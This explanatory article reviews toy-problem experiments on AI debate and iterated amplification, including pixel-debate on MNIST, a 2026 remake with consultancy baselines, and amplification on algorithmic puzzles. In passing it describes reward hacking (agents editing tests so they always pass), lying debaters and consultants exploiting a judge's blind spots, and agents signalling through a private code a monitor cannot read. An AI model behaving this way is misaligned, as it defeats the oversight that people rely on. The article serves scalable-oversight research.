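# Toy problems as evidence about AI debate and iterated amplification

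## Debate, iterated amplification and why they were first tested on small problems

Debate and iterated amplification are methods for training AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people supervising them. Researchers at OpenAI proposed both in 2018. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) described a game in which two AI agents argue and a person picks the winner. A few months later, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) described a way for a person to answer hard questions with help from copies of the model being trained. Both methods are attempts at scalable oversight, which means supervising an AI system on tasks where its overseer cannot directly tell good work from bad.

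Language models of the time could not sustain an argument, so nobody could test either method in its intended form. Researchers instead built toy problems, small tasks that are easy to run, have known answers, and keep only one feature of the real problem. Much of the evidence about the two methods still comes from such tasks, and it is unclear how well it applies to the real problem.

### The supervision problem

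Suppose someone asks an AI assistant where to go on vacation and it answers "Alaska". The person has no good way to tell whether this is excellent advice, because checking it would mean comparing Alaska with every other destination, including drawbacks they have never thought of. If training rewards the assistant whenever the person likes the answer, the assistant learns to name places that sound appealing. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of tuning language models, has the same weakness because it rewards a model according to people's ratings of its outputs. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, RLHF teaches models to sound truthful, whether or not they are.

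People can supervise AI systems on many tasks by demonstrating the task or judging the result. A person can label photographs for a model to imitate, and someone who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still recognize a good one. Irving and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an answer contains a flaw too subtle for a person to notice unaided. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its criticism might be false, so someone has to be able to dispute it, and that reply might be false too.

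The problem has become more practical since 2018. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a theoretical paper, gives the example of software agents trained in slightly misconfigured environments, where they edit the test cases to always pass and leave the problem unsolved. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well with the judge or reward signal without doing what it was meant to reward. Even an expert would find it very hard to judge such an agent's full output directly.

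### The debate game

In its simplest form the game has five steps.

1. Both agents receive the same question.
2. Each agent states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge, who is the person or model that decides the debate, reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. One agent's gain is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), and training pushes each agent to maximize its chance of winning.

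The judge follows a simple instruction, such as choosing whichever agent said the most useful true thing. The two agents can be copies of one model playing against itself, as in the systems that had recently mastered Go. After training, a user can stop after step 2 and take the answer, because a well-trained agent opens with the answer it expects to be able to defend.

In the vacation case, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans toward Bob. Alice objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side has no argument left that it expects to change the judge's mind.

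All the possible arguments form an enormous tree, and a debate follows one path through it. Alice and Bob never discuss beaches or the weather in Hawaii, and they don't need to. If both players are strong, each has steered toward the path that suits them best, so the result is evidence about the rest of the tree. Similarly, an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is probably better by watching one game to the end, without understanding the moves.

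The case for debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, liars lose to opponents who expose them, and honesty is the winning strategy. Irving and colleagues call the claim empirical and expect that its truth may vary between settings. They also hope that training will find the honest strategy and stay there, and that agents trained by debate will be about as capable as agents trained with no safety measures. Neither follows automatically from the claim about lying, so an experiment can support that claim without supporting either hope.

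The claim could fail, for example, if the judge already believes the lie and rejects the premises of any refutation. Irving raised another worry in an interview, Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). People are too slow to judge every training debate, so a model has to learn to predict their verdicts. Debate assumes that judging is easier than debating. If the judge model must reach human level before anyone can train the debaters, someone has to align the judge first, which is the kind of problem debate was meant to solve.

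### The amplification loop

Iterated amplification has no opponent in it. A person, H, works with copies of the model being trained, X.

1. H receives a question that is too hard to answer well alone.
2. H asks a smaller question that would help, and a copy of X answers it. H does this several times.
3. H combines the answers into an answer to the original question.
4. X learns to predict H's combined answer directly from the original question.
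5. The loop starts again with the improved X, which can now cope with harder subquestions.

Christiano and colleagues write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the team of a person, H, and copies of the model X. At the start X answers at random, so the team is no better than H alone, and X learns only answers that H could have given unaided. The team then uses those simple answers to work out slightly harder ones. At each stage the team should be a little smarter than X on its own, and X is trained to match the team, which improves as X does. To save H's time, a second model learns to imitate how H splits questions and combines answers, and it produces the training data. If everything works, X eventually approximates the answers that an exponentially large team of copies of H would have given. X need not reason the way the team did, because the training data includes only the question and the final answer.

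OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the announcement that accompanied the paper, uses the example of securing a computer network. A person could split the job into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two might interact. Further splitting leads to questions a person can answer, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The announcement states the assumptions that people can identify clear smaller components of any piece of the task and that they can do the smallest pieces themselves. Together, these mean that people can split hard questions into easier ones and still get correct answers.

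The paper itself requires only that the team beat a single copy of X, and a 10% improvement would already give a useful training signal. In support, it notes that organizations often outperform individuals. That seems a fair argument that X will keep improving for a while, but it is a less convincing argument that the final answers will be right, because splitting a question into parts can leave something out. In the Future of Life Institute interview, Irving gave the example of a group of people who assess a job applicant by breaking the decision into parts. None of them wants to discriminate, but none of them thinks to ask whether the applicant's name is affecting their answers. The bias gets into one subanswer after another, and no step in the procedure reveals it.

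Debate began as an attempt to understand amplification better. The main difference is that in basic amplification a human has to think of the revealing question, while in debate a model is rewarded during training for finding it. In theory, both methods can solve the same very large class of problems, although the proof treats the human as an error-free algorithm.

### Consultancy, the usual comparison

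To show that debate helps a judge, an experimenter needs to compare it with a condition without debate. Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy, the comparison that most later studies have adopted. In consultancy, a single agent argues unopposed for one answer. The experimenters assign the consultant the correct answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. The judge can question the consultant before deciding. In the original version, the consultant could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater, so that judges in both conditions saw the same amount of argument in each round.

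Consultancy is meant to be a worst case of RLHF. In both, a non-expert deals with one expert who may not be reliable, but consultancy deliberately includes the dishonesty that RLHF might produce by accident. This makes it somewhat less realistic, since a model trained with RLHF may well be right more than half the time.

Under the 50% rule, a judge who believes every consultant will score 50%, so a more persuasive consultant lowers the judge's accuracy. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how human overseers go wrong, cites an experiment in which judges agreed more with stronger consultants and became less accurate. The gap between debate and consultancy can therefore widen just because consultancy got worse. Comparing debate with the judge's unaided answers is a more demanding test. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models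 Do Not*, keep consultancy as a baseline but also record each judge's answer before the debate starts.

### What language models could do in 2018

Irving and colleagues wrote that dialogue models "remain far from human performance" and were difficult even to evaluate. The blog post announcing the method, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), called the language modeling of the day "insufficient for this task." GPT-2, one of the first language models to attract wide attention, came a year later. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, February 2019) still placed real debates in natural language "well beyond the capabilities of present AI systems." The next month Irving thought that shallow debates, with an answer and a single counterargument, might be feasible.

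OpenAI gave somewhat different reasons for testing amplification on small problems. Tasks beyond human scale were "too hard for a prototype project," and involving a person would add complications the team preferred to postpone.

Progress was slow even after language models improved. In the 2022 interview *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving*, Filan asked what had become of the idea. Irving answered that he had not yet implemented long debates over many rounds and that most of the major uncertainties remained.

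Models are now capable enough for experiments on debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both to solve mathematics problems and to criticize solutions, with a weaker model as judge. Their problems still had known answers, which they used to measure results but not in the debate training. Debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can check, but researchers can't tell whether a debate on such a question reached the right answer. Irving and Askell therefore list known true answers as the first requirement for a test task. Better models do not remove that requirement, so experiments on debate will always need stand-in questions with known answers.

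### Four substitutions

Small experiments depart from the intended setting in up to four places, and most depart in several at once.

The most visible change is a simpler task. Irving and colleagues used images of handwritten digits, and Christiano and colleagues used algorithmic puzzles such as finding the shortest path through a graph. Later studies moved on to reading comprehension and mathematics. A task can be too simple to provide much evidence. Irving and Askell ask that the wrong answer be plausible and that a full proof of the right one be too long to fit in the debate. Otherwise the honest debater wins for reasons unrelated to the game.

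Experimenters also use stand-ins for the debaters or experts. Michael and colleagues recruited people, including twelve members of a university debate team, as proxies for future AI systems. In the amplification experiments, a hand-written program split the questions in place of a human. The experimenters acknowledge that their results therefore "don't shed any light on whether humans can decompose interesting real world tasks." The method depends on that ability, and they had assumed it in the puzzles.

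These experiments also make the judge artificially weak. Scalable oversight is about systems that have more knowledge or skill than their overseers, and in 2018 few systems were ahead of people at anything suitable. Irving and colleagues therefore hid information from the judge, so the debaters' advantage was knowing more rather than thinking better. The judge in the digit game sees a handful of pixels, and the judges in the reading experiments have not read the story. A debater can show the judge a missing pixel or quote a missing sentence, but can't supply a missing ability to reason in the same way. In Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving himself asks along which dimension the debaters know more, and suggests that for a job like wiring a house it may not be the one the experiments tested. Some recent studies use a weaker model as the judge, which is closer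 to a gap in ability.

The last substitution is to use little or no training. Debate and iterated amplification are both training methods, but many debate experiments take a finished model, tell it which side to argue, and record who wins. In the proposed game, the agents choose their own answers, so nobody has to lie. More importantly, the claim about lying applies to the best available play, after training has searched for lies that work. Irving and Askell warn that honesty might win in a study with randomly chosen debaters only because nobody had practiced lying.

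The table shows which substitutions five of the studies made.

| Study | Task | Debater or expert | Why the overseer is weaker | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving and colleagues, 2018 | Naming a handwritten digit | A search program | The judge sees 4 or 6 pixels | None for the debaters |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2018 | Five algorithmic puzzles | A program replaces the person who splits questions | The program supplies only single steps | Full training of X |
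| Michael and colleagues, 2023 | Questions about short stories | People, and GPT-4 for comparison | The judge has not read the story | None for the model; people practiced |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Mathematics problems | A Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model | The judge is a smaller model | Full reinforcement learning |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Claims about little-known technologies | Claude Opus 4.5 | The judge is a non-expert or a weaker model | None |

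### From "it worked here" to "it will work there"

The inference in question is that a method that worked in an experiment will also work on AI systems stronger than their overseers. Kenton and colleagues make the parallel explicit by having a weaker model judge a stronger one, to stand for people, or models they trust, judging an AI system slightly beyond human level. The inference holds only if these substitutions preserve whatever the method's basic claim depends on, and if the method keeps behaving the same way as models go from the strengths tested to the strengths that matter.

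Irving has long doubted that it will. In *Safety at OpenAI* (2019), his slides for a talk, he guesses that debate and amplification have a threshold of judge strength. Debate can align agents much stronger than the judge if the judge is above that threshold, but otherwise it makes no progress or ends in disaster. If he is right, a result with one judge may be very weak evidence about another. The debaters' strength matters too. If Alice says there are no black swans and Bob cannot produce one, his failure is good evidence for her claim only if he is good at finding swans.

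Seven years later, Irving expressed much the same worry in 80,000 Hours' *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*. The reassuring evidence about today's models comes from training systems that are still below human level in many ways, and he said it "could all shift very suddenly" once they are not.

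## Debate over a few pixels of an image

Irving and colleagues ran the first experiment on debate with images of handwritten digits, using no language and no people. They wanted a game in which the debaters see more than the judge does. Two programs see a whole digit, and a judge sees a few of its pixels and has to decide which program has named the digit correctly. The judge did far better with pixels that the debaters chose than with random ones.

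In August 2026, a remake of the experiment added comparisons the original lacked. Debate still beat random pixels easily, but it barely beat some simpler methods. The researchers suspect that its advantage comes from a different source than the one described in the theory.

### How the game works

The digits come from MNIST, a standard collection of small images with light strokes on a black background. Irving and colleagues first trained the judge, a small neural network, to name a digit from six pixels picked at random from those that were not black. They trained a second judge in the same way on four pixels. On new images, again with random pixels, the six-pixel judge was right 59.4% of the time and the four-pixel judge 48.2%. They then froze both judges, so the debates could not change them.

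Each game has four steps.

1. Both debaters see the whole image. The experimenters have made one of them honest and the other a liar.
2. Each debater names a digit. The honest one names the true digit, and the liar names any other.
3. The debaters take turns revealing one non-black pixel, up to a total of four or six. They can't misreport a pixel, but they can choose pixels that mislead.
4. The judge network gives each of the ten digits a score based on the revealed pixels. The debater whose digit scores higher wins, and the other eight scores don't count.

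In the blog post that announced the method, Irving and colleagues describe a game in which the image shows a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, where the two digits look alike. The honest debater wins by revealing pixels in the top right corner, where most sixes are blank.

The debaters choose their pixels by Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, the program simulates 10,000 continuations of the game, applies the judge network to the pixels at the end of each one, and favors the moves that tend to lead to wins. A debater can therefore find out how the judge would respond to any set of pixels. The search stands in for extremely strong debaters and avoids the mistakes that a trained network would make on unfamiliar images.

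Irving and colleagues assigned the roles, instead of letting the agents choose their answers, to test whether a liar could ever win. If the honest debater beats every possible liar, honesty is the best strategy, and agents trained toward the best strategy should become honest. For each image they therefore played nine games, one for each wrong digit, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded. Tree search involves some luck, which would help a liar with nine attempts, so they averaged three runs of each lie.

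### Why the liar has to commit in advance

The table shows how often the judge named the right digit from random pixels, and how often the honest debater won.

| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Debate without commitment | Debate with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Irving and colleagues' intuition for the gain is that an image probably contains more pixels that convincingly support the truth than that convincingly support a lie. If so, six pixels are better evidence when an honest player picks three of them, even if a dishonest player picks the other three.

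Much of the gain depends on step 2. Without commitment, the liar doesn't name a digit and wins whenever the judge's favorite among all ten is wrong, so the honest debater has to find two or three pixels that rule out all nine wrong digits. With commitment, the honest debater has to rule out only one wrong digit and can use different pixels against a 6 than against an 8. Commitment helps more when pixels are scarce, adding 14.5 points with six pixels and 25.5 points with four.

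The same rule would apply to debates in language. Irving and colleagues say that Alice should lose if she recommends Alaska, hears the case for Bali, and then switches to Hawaii. Otherwise a liar could keep switching to new claims, and a short debate could not settle the question.

Kovařík and Carey (2019) argue in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that commitments of this kind are probably critical to the success of debate. In their example, the judge can inspect only one pixel of a photograph. One debater says the photograph shows a dog and points to a brown patch as its ear. The other says the patch is a collar on a white cat. Each new claim rules something out, so a liar has to keep inventing consistent details until one is specific enough for the judge to check. In the MNIST game, the only claim is the digit, so the experiment tests commitment in a very simple form. Irving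 and colleagues also built a website where people could play a richer version about cats and dogs.

In the original results with four pixels and no commitment, the honest debater won 68.4% of games when moving second but 51.0% when moving first, which is barely better than random pixels. With commitment, the gap was smaller, at 86.7% against 83.8%. In their mathematical model of debate, Kovařík and Carey show that when the order of play matters a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. That would count against the version without commitment, although some of the gap may come from imperfect search. In a later replication that varied the debaters' strength, moving second was a huge advantage for weak players but mattered little for strong ones.

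The lying debater succeeded mostly by claiming that a digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. Irving and colleagues think this may be an artifact of the rule that debaters can reveal only non-black pixels. The best way to show that a digit is not an 8 is to point to a black spot where an 8 would have a stroke, but the rule doesn't allow this.

### Knowing more instead of thinking better

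The debaters' extra knowledge stands in for greater ability. The whole image represents more information than a human could take in, and each pixel represents a point in an argument.

The substitution makes the judge's job easier in one way, because every pixel in the game is a true fact about the image and the judge network only has to combine a few of them. In a real debate, a debater can make a false statement or draw an invalid conclusion, and the judge may not be able to follow the refutation. The pixel game tests only whether a liar can mislead the judge by choosing which true facts to reveal.

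Digits are also an easy case for debate. In Kovařík and Carey's model, which they based on the pixel game, the world is a long list of features. The answer to a question is some function of those features, and each debater reveals up to N of them. Debate always produces the true answer if it depends on N features or fewer, because the honest debater can reveal all of them alone, but the result can be as wrong as possible if the answer depends on N + 1.

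For example, suppose the question is whether every switch in a row is on, and the answer is yes. The honest debater has to show every switch, while the liar doesn't have to show any. Asking whether the number of "on" switches is odd is just as bad, because one hidden switch leaves the judge at 50-50 no matter how many others the debaters have revealed. On some questions, a liar can also stall by raising an unlikely problem in one move, which the honest debater must then use a move to dismiss. Handwritten digits have few of these difficulties because a handful of well-chosen pixels usually identify the digit.

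The model also assumes that its judge updates correctly on each feature but treats the features as if nobody had selected them. The 2018 judges have the same weakness because they learned from random pixels. If a debater showed only three pixels, all from the bottom of a digit, a careful person would wonder what the debater was avoiding, but the frozen network would treat them as a random sample.

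### What the 2026 remake added

The remake uses six image datasets. Three are the standard ten-class datasets MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small color photographs of animals and vehicles). The other three are "whitened" versions of these, in which every class has the same average image and the same pairwise correlations between pixels. A linear classifier therefore does no better than chance on them, and a network has to use subtler patterns.

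The experimenters divided each image into 36 square cells and let the judge see four of them. As in 2018, they first trained the judge on random selections. They also confirmed that choosing cells well could greatly improve the judge's accuracy. On MNIST, the judge was right 60.6% of the time with four random cells, and 99.2% of the time when a selector picked the four cells that best supported a classifier's answer for the whole image. The classifier itself was also right 99.2% of the time.

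The most important addition was consultancy. A single agent, the proposer, chooses any class and picks all four cells, whereas the usual consultant has to argue for an assigned answer. The proposer's reward is the judge's confidence in the class it chose. Its only incentive to be honest is that the true class may be the easiest to support.

In debate, a second agent, the critic, reveals two of the four cells and tries to lower the judge's confidence. The agents either take one turn each, revealing two cells at a time, or alternate single cells over four turns. The proposer foresees these moves and names the class in which the judge will end up most confident.

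The main measure is how often the proposer names the true class. This makes sense because people would use the trained agent's answers without running a debate. It is also closer to the original proposal than the 2018 measure, since neither agent has an assigned side.

### Quantilizers, or how to weaken an agent

The remake also varies how strong the agents are, using quantilizers, an idea from a paper by Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). An agent that looks for the single best action according to an incomplete goal may find something disastrous. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced Taylor's paper, gives the example of a program that tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market, whether or not it causes a crash.

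A quantilizer searches less hard than an ordinary maximizer. It starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, such as the things a human might do in the same situation. It ranks those actions by how well they serve the goal and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times what that distribution would cause, however harm is measured. If q is 10%, the limit is ten times. As q shrinks toward zero, the agent approaches an ordinary maximizer and the guarantee becomes useless.

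In the remake, the trusted distribution is a random choice of cells. A full-strength agent always picks the best cells for its purpose, a weaker one picks at random from the best few hundred, and the weakest picks at random from all of them. The proposer always names the class with the best expected score, given how the cells will be chosen. It never picks a class at random, because a random class would be wrong nine times out of ten.

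The weakest setting is surprisingly accurate. There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells out of 36. If the choice is random, the best class to name is the one that the judge favors on average across all these selections. On MNIST, the judge is right only 60.6% of the time on a single random selection, but averaging cancels out most of the errors, so the class it favors on average is right 93.5% of the time.

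The earlier replication of the 2018 game contained a hint of this. A digit classifier in that study learned without any true labels. It was rewarded for a guess only if the guess won a debate, and the debaters were so weak that random play would have done about as well. The classifier still became much more accurate than the debates it learned from, probably because the errors canceled out there too.

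### Debate with a frozen judge

The table shows how often the proposer named the true class when the judge was frozen. Consultancy and debate are at full strength, and the debates have four turns. The random-cells column shows the judge's own accuracy.

| Images | Four random cells | Average over all selections | Consultancy | Debate | Whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% | 99.2% |
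| MNIST, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 99.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% | 90.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% | 70.9% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% | 69.6% |

Debate beats consultancy on all six, by 4.8 to 22.9 points. Consultancy gets worse as the consultant gets stronger. On whitened Fashion-MNIST, a consultant that sees the whole image and searches perfectly is right less often than the judge is when shown four random cells.

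This is a small example of reward hacking. A few of the 58,905 selections happen to make the judge very confident in a wrong class. A random selection will almost never be one of these, but a consultant searching for the highest possible confidence will find one every time. In a debate, the proposer controls only half the cells, so it can't assemble these selections, and accuracy stays about the same at every strength.

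Debate has little advantage, however, over the average for random selections. At full strength, it scores between 4.0 points below that average and 1.8 points above it. Even with the best debater strength chosen for each image set, and both agents equally strong, debate is ahead by at most 2.9 points, and by less than one point on four of the six sets.

The MNIST result looks very different depending on the baseline. An earlier post from 2026, *my personal research agenda version 1*, describes the same 36-cell game and reports about 95% for debate and 90% for consultancy. The post treats this as validation of the basic setup. The later numbers are practically the same, but the earlier comparison did not include the 93.5% from averaging. The 2018 experiment used only random pixels as a baseline. Against random pixels, debate gains 34.7 points in the remake's version of MNIST, but consultancy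 gains 29.8 points without a critic.

According to the remake, averaging would be much less useful outside image classification. Most parts of a picture of a shoe look at least slightly like a shoe, but random lines from a book would rarely help anyone answer a specific question about it. Averaging people's guesses over many random lines might produce a confident wrong answer. A person also couldn't look at 58,905 versions of an image, as a tiny network can.

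### Debate with a trained judge

In 2018, Irving and colleagues deliberately froze the judge. Training it together with the debaters requires true answers, which debate is meant to do without, so they thought joint training would be a particularly bad test.

The remake paper acknowledges that a judge trained on true answers is unrealistic, but gives a good reason for trying one. The theory behind debate assumes a judge that is limited only by computing power and that takes into account how the evidence was selected. The frozen judge meets neither assumption. If debate helps only when the judge is easy to fool, the experiment doesn't support the theory.

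They therefore trained a new judge for each method on the evidence that method produced. At every step, the agents found their best play against the current judge, and the judge then adjusted toward the true label. An exhaustive search at every step would have been too slow, so each method got 1,296 tries per image. For example, consultancy could try 1,296 random selections, while the two-turn debate could try 36 opening pairs with 36 replies to each.

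When the judge could also see which class the proposer had named, the advantage of debate disappeared. On MNIST, the proposer was right 94.4% of the time in consultancy and 94.1% in the best version of debate. On whitened Fashion-MNIST, the best version of debate reached 76.2% and consultancy 75.5%. In a separate run on CIFAR-10 with a smaller search, debate reached 46.0% and consultancy 44.9%, a difference the authors estimate is not significant. Four-turn debates did clearly worse than two-turn debates, at 88.9% on MNIST, and the authors have no clear explanation for this.

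The trained judge mostly learned to accept the proposer's claims. This is reasonable as long as it doesn't accept all of them. If it did, the proposer could name any class, and training would penalize the judge for the resulting errors. The judge has to reject detectable lies often enough that the proposer does worse by telling them than by telling the truth. But four cells are too few to detect every lie, so some still work.

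To test whether the judge used the structure of the debate, the experimenters also trained judges on the same cells in shuffled order, without showing which agent had revealed each one. Shuffling made almost no difference when the judge could see the proposer's class, but it made a large difference when the judge saw only the cells, as in 2018. In two-turn MNIST debates of that kind, the judge was right 92.3% of the time if it could tell the agents apart and 87.0% if it couldn't. Knowing which agent revealed each cell can evidently help a judge, but consultancy still did better, at 95.8%.

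Two failures during this work are relevant to designing debate experiments. In the first, the critic had to name a class immediately after the proposer. The proposer had often named the strongest class, so the critic's best option was to name the same one. The payoff was then zero whatever the agents revealed, so they revealed cells at random. The accuracy of judges that saw only the cells fell to about 58%, no better than with random evidence. Letting the critic name its class after all the cells are visible fixes the problem. This fix was preferred to forcing the agents to disagree, because for open-ended questions it is hard to tell whether two answers are different.

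In the second failure, the experimenters trained the judge only to predict whether the proposer's claim was true. For ten of the thirteen judges, the proposer's accuracy fell to roughly 10%, which is chance, while the judge's training error kept falling. The error probably fell because nearly all the claims were false, which made their truth easy to predict. In the remaining experiments, the experimenters trained the judge to identify the image's class.

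### What the critic contributes

The theory of debate predicts an advantage even with a careful judge. A single agent can convince such a judge of anything that has a proof short enough for the judge to check. Adding an opponent also makes it possible to establish that some move works against every possible reply. In the pixel game, the equivalent would be two cells that identify a digit no matter which two cells the critic adds.

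The remake found little sign of this advantage. Debate helped a lot when the judge was exploitable, but hardly at all once training had removed most of the judge's weaknesses. The remake's conclusion was that the critic mostly acted as a regularizer, meaning it kept the proposer away from extreme selections that fool the judge. Making the proposer choose its cells at random had almost the same effect.

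That explanation fits the evidence well, but the critic could still be useful. Human judges are more like the frozen judge in that nobody can fully train away their biases. Protection against an agent that searches for those biases would be valuable, whatever the mechanism. The pixel game can't show how far this protection extends, though, because a critic that can block a strange combination of cells may not be able to talk a person out of a persuasive false argument.

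A critic can also matter when the judge is trained. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) studies a game with a classifier called Arthur, a helper called Merlin who shows it part of an image, and an adversary called Morgana who tries to fool it. Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur can develop a private code. Suppose that pictures of boats and pictures of islands both contain sea and sky. Merlin can show sea whenever the answer is "boat" and sky whenever it is "island." Arthur will then classify every picture correctly, even though neither sea nor sky distinguishes boats from islands. Morgana can break the code by showing sky from a picture of a boat, so Arthur has to learn to answer "don't know" when shown only sea or only sky.

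They tested this on census data by training a classifier to accept only men while penalizing Merlin for revealing a person's sex. Without Morgana, Merlin signaled sex through education for men and working hours for women. When they required Arthur to resist Morgana at least 90% of the time, either Merlin revealed the real reason or the classifier's accuracy fell to 45%. The setup is quite different from debate because Merlin is rewarded for correct answers. But it shows that a critic can make the evidence more meaningful even when accuracy is already high without one. The remake mainly compared accuracy, so it could have missed this kind of benefit.

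The researchers behind the remake are cautious about generalizing from their result. Their judges were very small networks, and they think larger ones, judging more complex images, might make better use of a debate. They do not rule out that debate fundamentally beats consultancy in other settings. Image classification may offer few claims that can survive every reply. Their quantilized agents are also odd opponents, since they choose their cells partly at random but predict the rest of the game perfectly.

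The agents in these games also had no way to argue. One variant gave them a minimal way by letting an agent attach a single bit, a 0 or a 1, to each cell it revealed. The bits had no fixed meaning, so the agents and the judge could have developed a use for them during training. In practice, the bits mostly repeated the class that the proposer had already named, and accuracy barely changed.

This may have to do with the substitution Irving and colleagues made in 2018. Arguments help a judge that has the evidence but can't do all the reasoning. A judge with unlimited computing power doesn't need them, because it can work out what any evidence implies. According to the remake, debate therefore probably has the most to gain where the judge lacks computing power rather than evidence. Hiding most of an image leaves the judge short of evidence.

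## Iterated amplification on algorithmic puzzles

Unlike the judge in the pixel game, the learner in the first experiment on iterated amplification has every fact it needs, but it must work out what follows from them. Christiano and colleagues trained a model, X, on five kinds of puzzle without giving it the answers to the hard ones. A hand-written program, H, split each question into easier ones, and copies of X answered those. X learned the puzzles almost as fast as a model trained on true answers.

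The training loop can therefore work when problems are split correctly. Each puzzle has a known method for breaking it down, which guaranteed correct splits. Later experiments with language models often lacked this guarantee. In those experiments, errors also multiplied as a question split into more parts, a problem that is mild in such small puzzles.

### Five puzzles with known solutions

Each puzzle consists of a list of facts, such as the edges of a graph, and questions about them. X reads the whole list, while H can only look up single facts, always getting the correct value. The table describes the puzzles at full size and gives the number of times H was consulted during training.

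| Puzzle | Facts | Question | How H splits it | Calls to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | A rule that rearranges 64 elements | Where does an element end up after k applications? | Apply the rule half as many times, then do it again | 7,000 |
| Expression evaluation | 64 variables, each defined as a number or as a function of two others | What is the value of one variable? | Evaluate the two variables in its definition, then look up the function | 6,000 |
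| Union find | A set of separate trees, each with one labeled vertex | Which label belongs to this vertex's tree? | Find a vertex on the way to the label and ask again from there | 20,000 |
| Wildcard search | A value of -1, 0 or 1 for every six-digit binary string | What do the values add up to for all strings that fit a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
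| Shortest path | A graph with 64 vertices and 128 one-way edges | How far is it from one vertex to another? | Find the first step, ask for the distance from there, and add 1 | 24,000 |

Most of these splits are what a programmer would write, but the one for shortest path involves trial and error. H has no direct way to find the first step of a route, so it asks X for a suggestion, then gets a second candidate by asking X again or by picking a neighboring vertex at random. If both candidates are neighbors, H asks X for their distances to the destination and keeps the closer one. X's suggestions are worthless at first, so early progress has to come from the random picks.

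Training needed at most 24,000 calls to H per puzzle because H′, the network that learns to imitate H, split questions into subquestions to generate X's training answers.

### Following one question through training

In permutation powering, suppose the question is where element 5 ends up after 64 applications of the permutation. (The experiments stopped at 63, but 64 is easier to halve.) H asks X where element 5 is after 32 applications, and X answers 17. H then asks where element 17 is after 32 applications, and X answers 50. H gives 50 as the answer. If the number of applications is odd, H looks up one more application at the end.

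In this puzzle, the expert H cannot check either of the answers it gets from the model X. H's result is right only if X can already handle 32 applications of the permutation, which X learns to do by mastering smaller numbers of applications first.

1. X starts by answering at random. H can work out two or three applications by looking them up, so X first learns to copy those answers.
2. For four to seven applications, H asks X for two jumps of two or three. X can now supply these, so the team's answers become correct and X learns to give them directly.
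3. Jumps of four to seven then make eight to 15 applications possible, and these make 16 to 31 possible.
4. In the last stage of the experiment, X learns 32 to 63 applications from pairs of jumps half as long. One more round would add 64.

The stages overlap. X is trained on questions of every length from the beginning, but the training answers to the long ones are mostly wrong until X can answer the shorter ones.

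H could also keep splitting the question without X's help, but this would save no work because it would end with 64 single lookups, as many as following the element one application at a time. X answers in one pass and could find a different method. For instance, if element 5 returns to its starting point every ten applications, 64 applications have the same effect as four.

### Nearly as fast as learning from true answers

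For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of model directly on correct answers to puzzles of every difficulty. Amplification was at worst modestly slower than this direct training. They measured this on a mixture of small and large puzzles, and they say the curves look much the same on the hardest puzzles the model had reached.

The supervised model needed tens of millions of labeled examples per puzzle, while amplification consulted H between 6,000 and 24,000 times. Amplification reduced expert effort but not computation. X still trained on a huge number of questions, but H′ and X generated the answers. Each answer took between three and ten calls to both networks, which roughly doubled the computation per question.

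Christiano and colleagues expect the saving to carry over to realistic tasks, because splitting a question with X's help can't be harder than answering it alone. They also expect realistic tasks to require many more demonstrations, since H′ might have to be a good language model. This fits the table, where the two puzzles with the most complicated splits, union find and shortest path, needed the most calls to H.

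It was not obvious that the loop would be stable, because X's target keeps moving and nothing outside the team corrects a wrong answer. The puzzles also grew larger whenever X could predict 85% of the team's answers, whether or not those answers were right. To steady the process, the team used an average of recent versions of X instead of the latest one. The experiment's main contribution is to show that a loop like this can settle on correct answers.

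### What the experiment left out

Christiano and colleagues list four simplifications. The most important is using a program in place of a person. This leaves open whether people can split real tasks, which other researchers have tested with human participants, and whether a model could learn to imitate messy, inconsistent splits.

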